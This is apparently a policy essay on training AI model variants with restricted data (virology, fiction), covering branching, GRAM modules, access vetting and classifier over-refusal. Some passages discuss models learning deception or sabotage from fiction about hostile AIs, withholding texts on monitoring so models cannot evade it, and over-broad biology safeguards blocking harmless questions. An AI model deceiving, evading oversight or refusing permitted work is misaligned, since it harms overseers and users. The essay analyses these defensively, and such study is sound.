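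On present evidence, a developer worried about a model's conduct should add better text before it considers removing stories. On the article questions in the matched experiment, adding good examples reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points before post-training, while filtering reduced them by 14. After post-training, the reductions were 22 and four points. Adding examples also lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points, compared with about one point for filtering. But a developer can get most of the benefit by adding the examples at the end of pretraining, so it can improve a model it already has. This approach also doesn't require withholding anything from novelists.

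Further results could change this judgement. None of these studies removed only the fiction, so the effect of stories alone is still unknown, and the best comparison comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. The case for removal would be much stronger if larger models kept bad habits from fiction despite good examples and thorough post-training.

Even then, a developer would struggle to produce the writers' variant cheaply. To make a virology variant, the developer can train the public model further on the withheld papers. Doing the same with stories about hostile AIs would put the stories at the end of training, where documents about badly behaved AIs did the most harm in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Training the variant on the stories from the start might avoid that harm, but would require a second full pretraining run.

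Vetting the users would not help much either. Checking a virologist's credentials reduces the chance that someone will misuse the model, but the concern with the fiction variant is that the model itself will deceive or sabotage, whoever is using it. It would make more sense to let the fiction variant write text but give it no access to email, code or other tools. A developer could then offer it to any adult who wanted to write a story.

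Concern about a model's conduct is a better argument for withholding technical writing about how developers monitor and test their models than for withholding fiction. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in Transformer that a model that has not read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to get around them, and would be more likely to make mistakes that people could catch. Tice and colleagues also think that filtering may be worthwhile here. Filters are most successful at removing specific factual knowledge of this kind. The researchers who design the monitoring would also have an obvious use for a model trained on it, so a separate variant is easier to justify for them than for novelists.

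## The cost of making several variants

Training every variant from scratch, such as a virology variant for laboratories or a fiction variant for novelists, is prohibitively expensive, as Roland and colleagues say, but a developer has two cheaper options. It can *branch* a model, which means training one base model on filtered data, copying it, and training each copy further on some of the restricted text. Or it can train a single model with removable modules and choose which ones to leave in for each group of users.

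### Sixteen profiles at $200 million a run

Suppose a full pretraining run costs $200 million and the developer restricts four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. The price is invented, but leading models do cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Including or excluding each subject gives 16 possible capability profiles, so a separate run for each profile would cost $3.2 billion.

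Branching costs far less because the developer pays for general knowledge only once. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a general model on 1 trillion tokens of text and then trained specialised additions to it on 50 billion tokens each, or 5% as many. At that rate, adding one subject to a copy of the $200 million base model costs $10 million. Each of the four subjects belongs to eight of the 16 profiles, so the developer makes 32 additions, for $320 million. With the base model, the total comes to $520 million.

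The developer can save more by training one small add-on for each subject and loading only those a given user is allowed to use. The base model and four add-ons cost $240 million, if the add-ons work together. Removable modules need only one training run, but the model learns general material a little more slowly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts this penalty at 5% to 6% of training compute for an earlier modular method, so the table includes $12 million for it.

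| Method | General model, plus one with all four subjects | General model, plus one for each subject | All 16 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | $400 million | $1 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Full branches | $240 million | $240 million | $520 million |
| Add-ons that combine | $240 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| Removable modules | $212 million | $212 million | $212 million |

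In general, let *C* be the price of a run, *n* the number of restricted subjects and *b* the cost of adding one subject as a share of *C*. Making every profile then costs

- 2ⁿ*C* with separate runs,
- *C*(1 + *bn*2ⁿ⁻¹) with full branches, and
- *C*(1 + *bn*) with add-ons.

For ten subjects, these costs come to about $205 billion, $51 billion and $300 million. Full branching is therefore also too expensive if the developer makes every combination, but most of the 1,024 profiles would probably have no customers.

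The 5% figure is probably too high for a narrow subject. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, the training data included 40 million tokens of virology and 16 billion of general text. A branch trained on the virology and an equal amount of general text would need 0.5% as much training as the base model, or $1 million at the assumed price. A second model for a biosecurity laboratory would therefore add between 0.5% and 5% to the developer's training bill, whereas training it from scratch would double the bill.

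### Whether a branch is good enough

A branch that takes little compute to train is no use if the extra training damages the model. When Shi and colleagues continued training their general model on creative writing alone, its score for writing poems rose from 47.8 to 67.5, but its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 55.9 to 31.5. A novelist might accept that loss, but it would be unacceptable to a virologist who also needs help with statistics.

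Developers can limit the damage by mixing general text into the extra training, or by freezing the base model and training only a small set of added weights. The second method is usually *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which learns a compact correction to the model's existing weights. Developers can store this correction, called an adapter, separately and load it when needed, which makes LoRA a natural way to build the add-ons in the table.

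Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a subject this late may work less well than including the subject in pretraining. But the protein models described earlier recovered most of their lost ability when researchers trained them on the withheld sequences, which suggests that the problem is not universal. Roland and colleagues ran the most direct test for language models, comparing branches with separately trained models and with their own modular method, GRAM.

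### How GRAM works

A standard language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism gives each token information from the tokens before it, and then a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. GRAM adds its modules only to the MLPs, where earlier research suggests models store much of their factual knowledge.

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of neurons to the MLP in every layer for each restricted subject. In the 800-million-parameter version, each of the 24 layers has 6,400 general neurons and another 640 for each of four subjects. A subject's module consists of its neurons in all 24 layers.
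2. When the model trains on a batch of general text, the general weights make the prediction and learn from their errors. One time in five, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns. This gets the general weights used to working with or without modules.
3. When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together, while the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the result. The general weights learn from only about half of these batches and stay frozen for the rest.
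4. After training, the developer keeps the modules that a group of users may have and deletes the others.

If *x* is the input to one of these blocks, the output is

*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*),

where *E*₁ is the general part and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Values in between also work. When Roland and colleagues raised a module's *m* gradually from 0 to 1, the model steadily got better at that subject, and its performance on general text barely changed. A developer could in principle give a user partial access to virology.

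### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score their models by *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Raw losses are hard to compare because a small improvement late in training can take as much computing as a large one early on. So they convert each loss into a *compute ratio*, which expresses a model's performance on a subject as a fraction of the training an ordinary model would need to match it.

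They first train a baseline model on all the data and fit a curve to its loss on a subject after *s* training steps:

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α).

Here *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the measurements. Turning the curve around gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached any given loss ℓ:

*s*(ℓ) = (*A*/ℓ)^(1/α) − *s*₀.

The compute ratio is *s*(ℓ) for the model being tested, divided by *s*(ℓ) for the finished baseline.

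For example, suppose *A* is 8, α is 0.1 and *s*₀ is zero. After 10,000 steps, the baseline's loss on virology text is about 3.18. A variant without the virology module has a loss of 3.35, which is only 5% higher. But the baseline reached that loss after about 6,000 steps, 40% fewer, so the variant's compute ratio is 0.6.

Much of predicting a virology paper depends on ordinary English and general science, which the variant still has, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that it has 60% of the knowledge of virology. Models that never trained on a subject score well above zero for the same reason. A model trained on filtered data is the useful comparison, since GRAM is meant to replace it.

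### Stories, viruses and Lisp

Roland and colleagues began with two million short children's stories on 48 topics. They trained models of 26 million parameters and treated four topics as restricted, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. They compared one GRAM model with five models trained separately on filtered data. One of the five had none of the restricted topics, and each of the others had one. On average, the two methods were nearly level:

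| Text | GRAM | Separate filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Restricted topic left in | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Restricted topics removed | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Removed topics after recovery fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The researchers also had the models continue a story in which a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound. With the alien module on, he finds a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module deleted, he sees tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model, which was trained without alien stories, also wrote about a robot.

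In the story models, never letting the general weights learn from restricted text gave a ratio of 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general ones. Always letting them learn from it raised the ratios to 0.89 and 0.97. A developer using GRAM has to choose between a better general model and more complete removal when deciding how often to allow this.

The 800-million-parameter experiment used papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary code. The restricted subjects made up about 1% of the training text. Roland and colleagues included ordinary scientific papers in the general data and prepared them in the same way, so that the results would reflect knowledge of the subjects rather than familiarity with how papers look. GRAM again performed about as well as five separately trained models,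 using a fifth of the training compute. In sample sentences, deleting a module mainly worsened the model's predictions of specialist words, such as "latency" in virology and "scission" in nuclear physics, and had almost no effect on grammar or everyday vocabulary.

The researchers then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods had more effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model of each type at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, so chance may have affected those results.

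At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept because of a technical detail in its training. The smaller GRAM models had combined their updates in a way that let general text dilute what the modules learned, and the researchers had compensated with extra restricted text. They fixed the dilution for the largest model but forgot to remove the extra text. In a test at 200 million parameters, the same fix raised the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. This shows how easily a detail of the training code can change what a module learns, though it doesn't undermine the main result.

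### The tie with LoRA

In the main 800-million-parameter comparison, LoRA branches did about as well as GRAM. They matched filtering on general text and on both retained and removed subjects, and they resisted recovery fine-tuning just as well. They also performed comparably at every size up to 5 billion parameters. This helps developers with limited budgets, since LoRA is already a standard tool and the base model requires nothing unusual beyond filtered data.

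The comparison may favour LoRA, because each restricted subject was small and the models trained on it only once. A small adapter might run out of capacity if it had to hold a whole scientific literature. The results seem to depend less on GRAM's extra neurons than on whether the model trained on the restricted text throughout pretraining or only at the end. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules from LoRA adapters, or replaced the adapters in a branch with extra neurons, the results hardly changed.

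They found that GRAM did better in two situations, one of which was combining subjects. GRAM's virology score stayed the same when all four modules were on, even though the model had never trained with more than one active. When the researchers loaded all four LoRA adapters together, performance fell in every category. So the table's figure of $240 million for 16 profiles made from add-ons is optimistic. A developer using LoRA might have to train a separate adapter for each combination someone needs, which at the assumed prices could cost as much as full branching.

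Roland and colleagues tested the other situation, missing labels, by training models of 400 million parameters after deleting the subject labels from half the data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so their general models learned virology from it. GRAM turned on every module for unlabelled text and let the whole network learn. After the researchers removed all the restricted modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its score on general text was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

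This matters because labelling a web-scale corpus accurately is hard. But the researchers deleted labels at random, and a real classifier's mistakes would follow a pattern. It might label nearly every virology paper but miss nearly every forum post about the same experiments. The module would then have little chance to learn what the posts look like. To get good results, the researchers also had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual size relative to the rest of the network. On the Alignment Forum, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues write that GRAM's advantages over LoRA rest on two isolated experiments that may not generalise.

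### Earlier ways to keep knowledge in one place

GRAM builds on several older designs. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave a model a separate block of neurons, or expert, for each of eight kinds of text, such as court opinions and medical papers. A developer could add an expert later, or remove one to restrict access to material such as hate speech. The weakness of DEMix for tiered data is that text in one category never passes through another category's expert. The expert for a small restricted subject therefore has to learn much of basic language, as well as the subject, from that subject's text alone. When Roland and colleagues tried DEMix on the children's stories, it scored only 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. GRAM avoids this problem because its large general block processes all the text.

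In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of choosing which weights learn from which data. They also discovered why this can work when some labels are missing. In one experiment, they confined what a model learned about the word "California" to a single position in its internal activity. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, although nobody had labelled them. They call this *absorption*. Once part of the network has specialised in a subject, it helps predict related unlabelled text, which leaves fewer errors for the rest of the network to learn from.

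The researchers tested the method on virology in a model of 700 million parameters, using 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "RNA", to decide what to confine. They deleted the chosen neurons, repaired the model with a little ordinary text, and trained it briefly on two documents about hazardous biology. Its loss on other hazardous biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary web text was only 0.032 higher. This result is impressive for such a crude rule, but the deletion badly damaged the model's general ability before the repair.

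Shilov and colleagues, whose team included Anthropic researchers, reduced this kind of damage with a variant called *selective gradient masking*. When a model trains on restricted text, their method calculates every update as usual but applies only the updates to the restricted weights. They tested it on a mixture of English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the restricted subject. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the general weights were trained on 144 million tokens of it but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million. Leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest they tested had only 64 million parameters.

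In a second test, Shilov and colleagues confined biology knowledge within a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia so that they could remove it. Strict filtering also discards articles on medicine and chemistry, because they contain some biology. Their model kept those articles, yet after the removal it was worse at biology than a strictly filtered model. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as much as after an unlearning method.

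A month before the GRAM paper, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) applied the idea at a much finer scale in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. The model could not give every article its own neurons, so it activates a different set of 100 from a shared pool of 8,000 for each article. Switching off an article's set removed facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles repeat.

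Turning off the neurons for a single source suits a publisher that wants one article withdrawn, but it doesn't help much with hazardous knowledge, because a virology finding usually appears in many papers. The developer would need to treat the whole subject as one source. Ghosal and colleagues tested a similar grouping with the seven Harry Potter books. With the relevant neurons off, the model continued the opening line of the first novel with an account of a city council meeting. It also relearned the books no faster than a model that had never been trained on them, whereas 10 steps of fine-tuning reversed the effect of an unlearning method.

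Modules could also solve a problem with the fiction variant. Adding stories about hostile AIs at the end of training seems to do the most harm, but training a second model on them from the start would cost another $200 million. With a module, the developer could include the stories throughout pretraining, then remove what the model learned from them in every version except the one for novelists. The closest evidence is a toy experiment in which Cloud and colleagues trained a program to walk to either of two targets on a small grid. They kept the two behaviors in separate modules and could switch off the unwanted one. Nobody has shown that a language model's tendency to deceive could be confined to a module as cleanly.

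### Data owners who keep their data

Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for organisations, such as hospitals, that want their data to improve a model but can't hand it over. Each data owner downloads the same public 7-billion-parameter model and adds a new expert to it. The owner trains the expert on its own computers while the public part stays frozen, then shares only the expert's weights. A router decides which experts process each token. Because no other part of the model was trained on the owner's data, deleting the expert removes that data's influence completely.

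The researchers combined the public model with seven experts, including ones for news, mathematics and creative writing. Average performance on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. The combined model scored 62.2 on poems without losing general knowledge, as the model trained on creative writing alone had. Removing the news expert made the combined model worse at writing news but hardly affected anything else.

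In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data apart, scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together with twice the compute scored 51.5. FlexOlmo did slightly better than a jointly trained model with equal compute. It also takes more compute to run, because several experts process each token. A three-expert version needed 2.5 times as much compute per answer as an ordinary model of the same base size, while a GRAM module widens each MLP by only a tenth.

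The advantage for tiered data is that the AI developer never needs to hold the restricted material. A laboratory with its own measurements of dangerous viruses could train the expert inside its secure computing platform and pay for that training itself. But it could not treat the expert's weights as harmless, because they give the model its knowledge of those viruses.

### What the training bill leaves out

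Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, so nobody knows whether deleting the virology module would stop a model from helping to plan an experiment. They worked only with pretrained models and don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. If the post-training conversations included expert answers about viruses, for instance, the general weights might learn some of the virology the developer had kept out of them.

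Post-training may also have to differ between variants. The public model should say that it can't help with an advanced virology question instead of guessing, while the laboratory's model should answer it. The developer then has to test each profile for safety, because knowledge of both virology and specialised code might enable harm that neither does alone. If post-training and testing cost $2 million per profile (another invented figure), 16 profiles would cost $32 million, which is more than the $28 million that modules save over add-ons in the table. Testing is therefore a good reason to offer few profiles, even when the training method can produce more at no extra cost.

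Serving the models costs money too. With separate runs or full branches, the developer has to keep a complete copy of each variant running on separate machines, whether or not anyone is using it. Suppose the smallest practical installation costs $50 an hour, or $438,000 a year. If 20 laboratories shared the cost of a virology variant, each would pay about $22,000 a year. That would matter little to a well-funded vaccine company, but it might matter to a university group. The developer could instead start the variant on request, but users would have to wait for it.

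Adapters and modules avoid most of this expense because many users can share one copy of the general model. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, full branches for five profiles took five times as many parameters to store as the baseline, while four GRAM modules together added only about a quarter. But a shared installation keeps the virology weights on the same machines that serve the public. A mistake in the software that assigns modules to users could turn the virology module on, although a jailbreak could not. For its most dangerous subjects, a developer might reasonably pay for separate machines and delete those modules from all the others.

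With modules, the developer also has to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining begins. If a new hazard becomes apparent a month after release, the developer has no module for it to delete. A developer that uses branches has the same trouble removing knowledge from its base model, but it can add a new permitted specialism at any time by training only one more branch.

For a developer that wants two to five variants, branching a filtered model is currently the better choice because it uses familiar tools and the extra training is cheap for a leading lab. GRAM becomes worth its added complexity if many customers need unusual combinations of subjects, or if the data labels are too poor for a filter to produce a safe base model.

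## Deciding who may use which variant

A developer that has trained a virology variant still has to decide who may use it. Wybitul proposes that chatbot providers check credentials answer by answer. Carter and Butchello's framework, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in January 2026, calls for developers to vet people before giving them a specialised biological model. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the second approach, vetting organisations before giving them a model with looser safeguards than the public gets.

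### Credentials for each subject

Under Wybitul's scheme, a provider and its expert advisers divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then decide what a user must prove to access each one. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and the antibody question requires a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks the user's credentials. A user who lacks the required credential sees a message explaining which check to complete. When the classification is uncertain, the system could log the answer and review it before releasing it.

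Existing lists of dangerous organisms are too coarse for deciding who may use which variant. Working with a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining, growing and purifying it and operating specialised equipment, and a user might ask about only one of these. Experts would have to rate each piece of knowledge separately, according to how often people use it for good or for harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial model because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But Wybitul concedes that some dangerous projects may break down into pieces that harmless research also needs.

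An identity check costs less than $2 through a commercial service, and each user needs only one. It would mostly give investigators a record to follow and deter people who want to stay anonymous. For the riskiest categories, Wybitul would rely on existing certificates, such as government approval to handle dangerous pathogens. That is a much stronger test, but a scientist who designs vaccines entirely on a computer may never have needed such approval.

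If a provider asks for credentials only where its model would otherwise refuse, nobody is worse off, because a user who declines the check gets the same refusal as before. To stop an attacker who splits a harmful request into mundane questions, the provider also has to ask for credentials on questions the model now answers freely, so honest users must pass a check or lose those answers.

Wybitul argues that this burden is small in pathogen biology. In a dataset of one million anonymised conversations with Claude, he found that 0.85% had a topic label containing fragments such as "virus", "genom" or "cell". He treats this as the upper limit for a badly designed system that required credentials for every question related to pathogens. For comparison, he notes that one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

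The estimate is rough. The conversations came from Claude's free and standard paid plans, so they exclude laboratories that use the model through an API. An average over all users also doesn't show which users face the checks. A rate of 0.85% could mean that every user faces a check about once in 118 conversations, or that fewer than one user in a hundred faces one in nearly every conversation. A virologist's experience would be closer to the second.

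The scheme also depends on the classifier, which is often less capable than the model it monitors and may miss a disguised request. Wybitul sketches an alternative that uses removable modules, though he calls it entirely theoretical. If a model kept its virology knowledge in one module, the system could check credentials whenever that module became active. An attacker who kept the module inactive would avoid the check but lose the knowledge.

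### Tiers for biological tools

Carter and Butchello designed their framework for specialised models, such as those that predict the effects of mutations, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Its checks on users depend on how dangerous the model is and on whether the user will receive the whole model or only send it requests.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
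|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General protein or genome model that nobody has validated experimentally | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
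| 4 (high) | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

For tools above the lowest level, API access relaxes the requirements by one step, because the host can still monitor how people use the tool. Carter and Butchello would also use licences to forbid people from passing on the full model at levels 3 and 4.

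To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who must show a reason for access also completes a call or a government ID check, then shows that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications or conferences. At the strictest level, the developer looks at grant documents or the institution's oversight of the project, and may contact a colleague who knows about the project. Carter and Butchello took much of this from companies that make DNA to order. Those companies go further for risky sequences and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

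A model's risk level can rise if it is trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms. A variant trained on a laboratory's unpublished measurements of dangerous viruses would therefore probably belong at level 4. A vaccine company could query that variant after giving a good reason, but would need to document a particular project before downloading it. With tiered training data, the people who classify the data could give the developer a provisional risk level before training begins.

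The project check is the most useful part of the framework for very hazardous models because it covers what the user plans to do. It is also the hardest to run. Carter and Butchello warn that institutions with little money or high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even the simple registration process for level 2. They recommend shared platforms to handle access for many developers.

### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

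In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Classifiers on Fable screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through distillation. When they flag one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives the same account of the shared model and the rerouting.

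Safeguard-based variants let a developer create different capability profiles without a separate training run for each. For example, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the organisations that got Mythos 5. It also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

The biology programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, approved professionals use Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while all its other safeguards stay on. Mythos 5.1 is identical to the public Fable 5.1 except for its safeguards. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the programme and enrol its first participants. At launch, only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic said it was working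 with the government to admit others, including international partners.

The programme also covers the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for the newest restricted model, which again shares its weights with the public version. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a parallel programme for security teams now has three levels of access, and each team applies for the level that suits its work.

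Sending sensitive questions to a weaker model protects people only while that model stays weak. On Anthropic's test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users, scored 79.1%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5 is generally available, so protection depends more on its own safeguards as it catches up with the Mythos models. Anthropic says its public models, including Opus 5.5, block most cybersecurity work.

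### GPT-Rosalind's extra training data

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) says the company made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, on data related to beneficial work in the life sciences. OpenAI also trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. On a test of practical laboratory work, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

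GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is therefore a data-based variant, which OpenAI made by branching, the method described earlier. But its extra data isn't the hazardous material that a tiered scheme would hold back. OpenAI did not specifically train it on virology or on creating biological threats, and virology troubleshooting was the one biological risk test on which it scored below GPT-5.5. Withholding GPT-Rosalind does not make the public model, GPT-5.5, any less capable of helping an attacker. GPT-5.5 still has the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts, and OpenAI treats both models as having reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk.

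The restriction mainly lets OpenAI relax its other safeguards. Automated systems can block unsafe answers from its flagship models as the models write them, but OpenAI doesn't use such blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It relies on vetting, the model's trained refusals, customer contracts, and monitoring that can lead it to investigate or cut off access. Scientists get fewer interruptions, but OpenAI may discover a harmful answer only after somebody has read it.

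OpenAI requires an applicant to show that it has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, oversight of its research and the ability to control who uses the model. It also checks that applicants outside government are genuine businesses. An approved organisation must limit the model to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders, which leaves much of the vetting of individuals to their employer.

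OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* directs companies with business agreements to one application process and laboratories at American universities to another, the Rosalind Academic Plan. Buying a subscription doesn't give access. A biodefence programme helps trusted developers build tools for pandemic preparedness, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announced access for selected government bodies in the United States and allied partners. In September 2026, GPT-Rosalind left its trial phase and became available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

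OpenAI has since added a system card addendum for a successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, to its *Deployment safety* page. This description of the extra training data applies to version 5.5, and OpenAI may have built the successor differently.

### Harmless questions that set off the safeguards

When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards caught and rerouted almost every question about biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic had expected frustration. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose a very broad classifier so it could release the model for other purposes without waiting weeks or months for a better classifier.

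By August, Anthropic had rewritten its rules for which biology questions are sensitive, consulted experts on them and retrained the classifier. As a result, Fable passed about 85% fewer biology questions to another model in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork benefited most. Fable still passed on questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their research.

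Anthropic first described the 85% as a fall in all biology-related handovers, but later, when announcing Fable 5.1, as a fall in handovers of harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A large fall in all biology-related handovers could come partly from handing over fewer dangerous questions. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but the percentage doesn't show how often the classifier misses it.

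The average of under 5% of sessions has the same weakness as Wybitul's 0.85%. A programmer may never notice the safeguards, while a virologist could trigger them in almost every working session. The virologist can use the leading model for work only through a verification programme, so a slow or mistaken decision on their application matters much more to them than the classifier's average error rate.

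Some errors are unavoidable because harmless and harmful projects can involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked all work on isolating toxins would have obstructed captopril's development, but one that allowed such work whenever a user mentioned a medicine would be easy to fool.

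### People without the right institution

Vetting favours people who already have good connections. Carter and Butchello found that common measures of legitimacy disadvantage users at newer, poorer or less conventional organisations, especially in the Global South. For example, a professor at a famous university can easily provide an institutional email address, but someone who works alone can't. Wybitul's biosafety certificates present a similar problem because some countries don't issue them.

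Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and OpenAI's academic plan is for American universities. Cheaper subscriptions don't remove restrictions on access. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists around the world (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026), but a virologist with one of those places would still need separate approval to use the most capable model for virology.

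Carter and Butchello mainly reply that hosted access can include more people than an open release. Anyone may download an open model, but running it takes computing power and technical skill that a small laboratory may not have. A well-designed API removes both obstacles. They also suggest that developers accept a reasonable explanation from an applicant who lacks the usual evidence. One of their interviewees wanted a person to make these decisions instead of an automated system. Wybitul likewise proposes manual approval for researchers who can't get a certificate.

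These measures would help applicants whose requests reach a reviewer, but not those whose country is excluded from the start. Developers may have legal or security reasons for such exclusions, and a government may impose them. The exclusions still reduce safety as well as fairness, since an outbreak can begin in a country whose laboratories have no access. A developer could limit this harm by approving public health laboratories in many countries before an emergency, when there is time to check them properly.

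Rejected applicants also need to know why they were turned down. AI companies have even less obligation to explain their decisions than NIH's data access committees do, so the deadlines and neutral appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data would be sensible minimum requirements for access to AI models too.

### Privacy and monitoring

Checking credentials ties a person's questions to their real name. Wybitul warns that this could enable surveillance and that a leak would expose what people had asked. The harm could be serious for a scientist working on a politically sensitive disease, and a drug company's questions might reveal what it plans to develop. He recommends clear privacy policies and tools that let a provider study how people use a model without reading individual conversations.

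Monitoring can require a developer to keep user data, because investigators may need to look back to spot an attack spread across many conversations. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, even for business customers. It promised to log every time an employee looked at this data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it.

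After customers objected to the data retention policy, among other things, Anthropic developed an alternative, described in *Made with Fable 5.1*, that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review.

That improves privacy, and it suits a company whose main worry is that outsiders will see its research. It works less well for catching a rogue scientist who has influence over the people reviewing the alerts, or an organisation whose management is the problem. For the most hazardous subjects, a developer could require some independent review as a condition of access. Applicants who refuse could still use the public model.

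### Real scientists with harmful aims

A developer can check an applicant's passport and publications, but these don't show what the applicant will do next. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) discusses five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Such research doesn't prove that there was a weapons programme, but it shows why a developer can't assume that scientific training guarantees safe use, since the people best able to benefit from a virology variant are also best able to misuse it.

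Scientists in state weapons programmes are the hardest applicants to screen. Anthropic cites an assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active chemical or biological weapons programmes. A scientist in one of these could have a doctorate, a real laboratory and a plausible vaccine project. With good documents, this person would pass most of the checks that Carter and Butchello propose, although a call to an independent colleague might raise doubts.

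The amount of vetting a developer needs depends on how rare malicious applicants are and how much harm they could do. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 for a virology variant intends harm, and the checks approve 90% of honest applicants but only 10% of malicious ones. The odds that an approved user is malicious are then

odds after vetting = odds before vetting × (share of malicious applicants approved / share of honest applicants approved),

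which comes to about 1 in 90,000. Suppose also that approving one malicious user does a million times as much harm, on average, as approving an honest one does good. Access would still do more harm than good on these invented figures. The developer would have to reject more than 99% of malicious applicants, or stop about 91% of the malicious users it approved before they did any damage.

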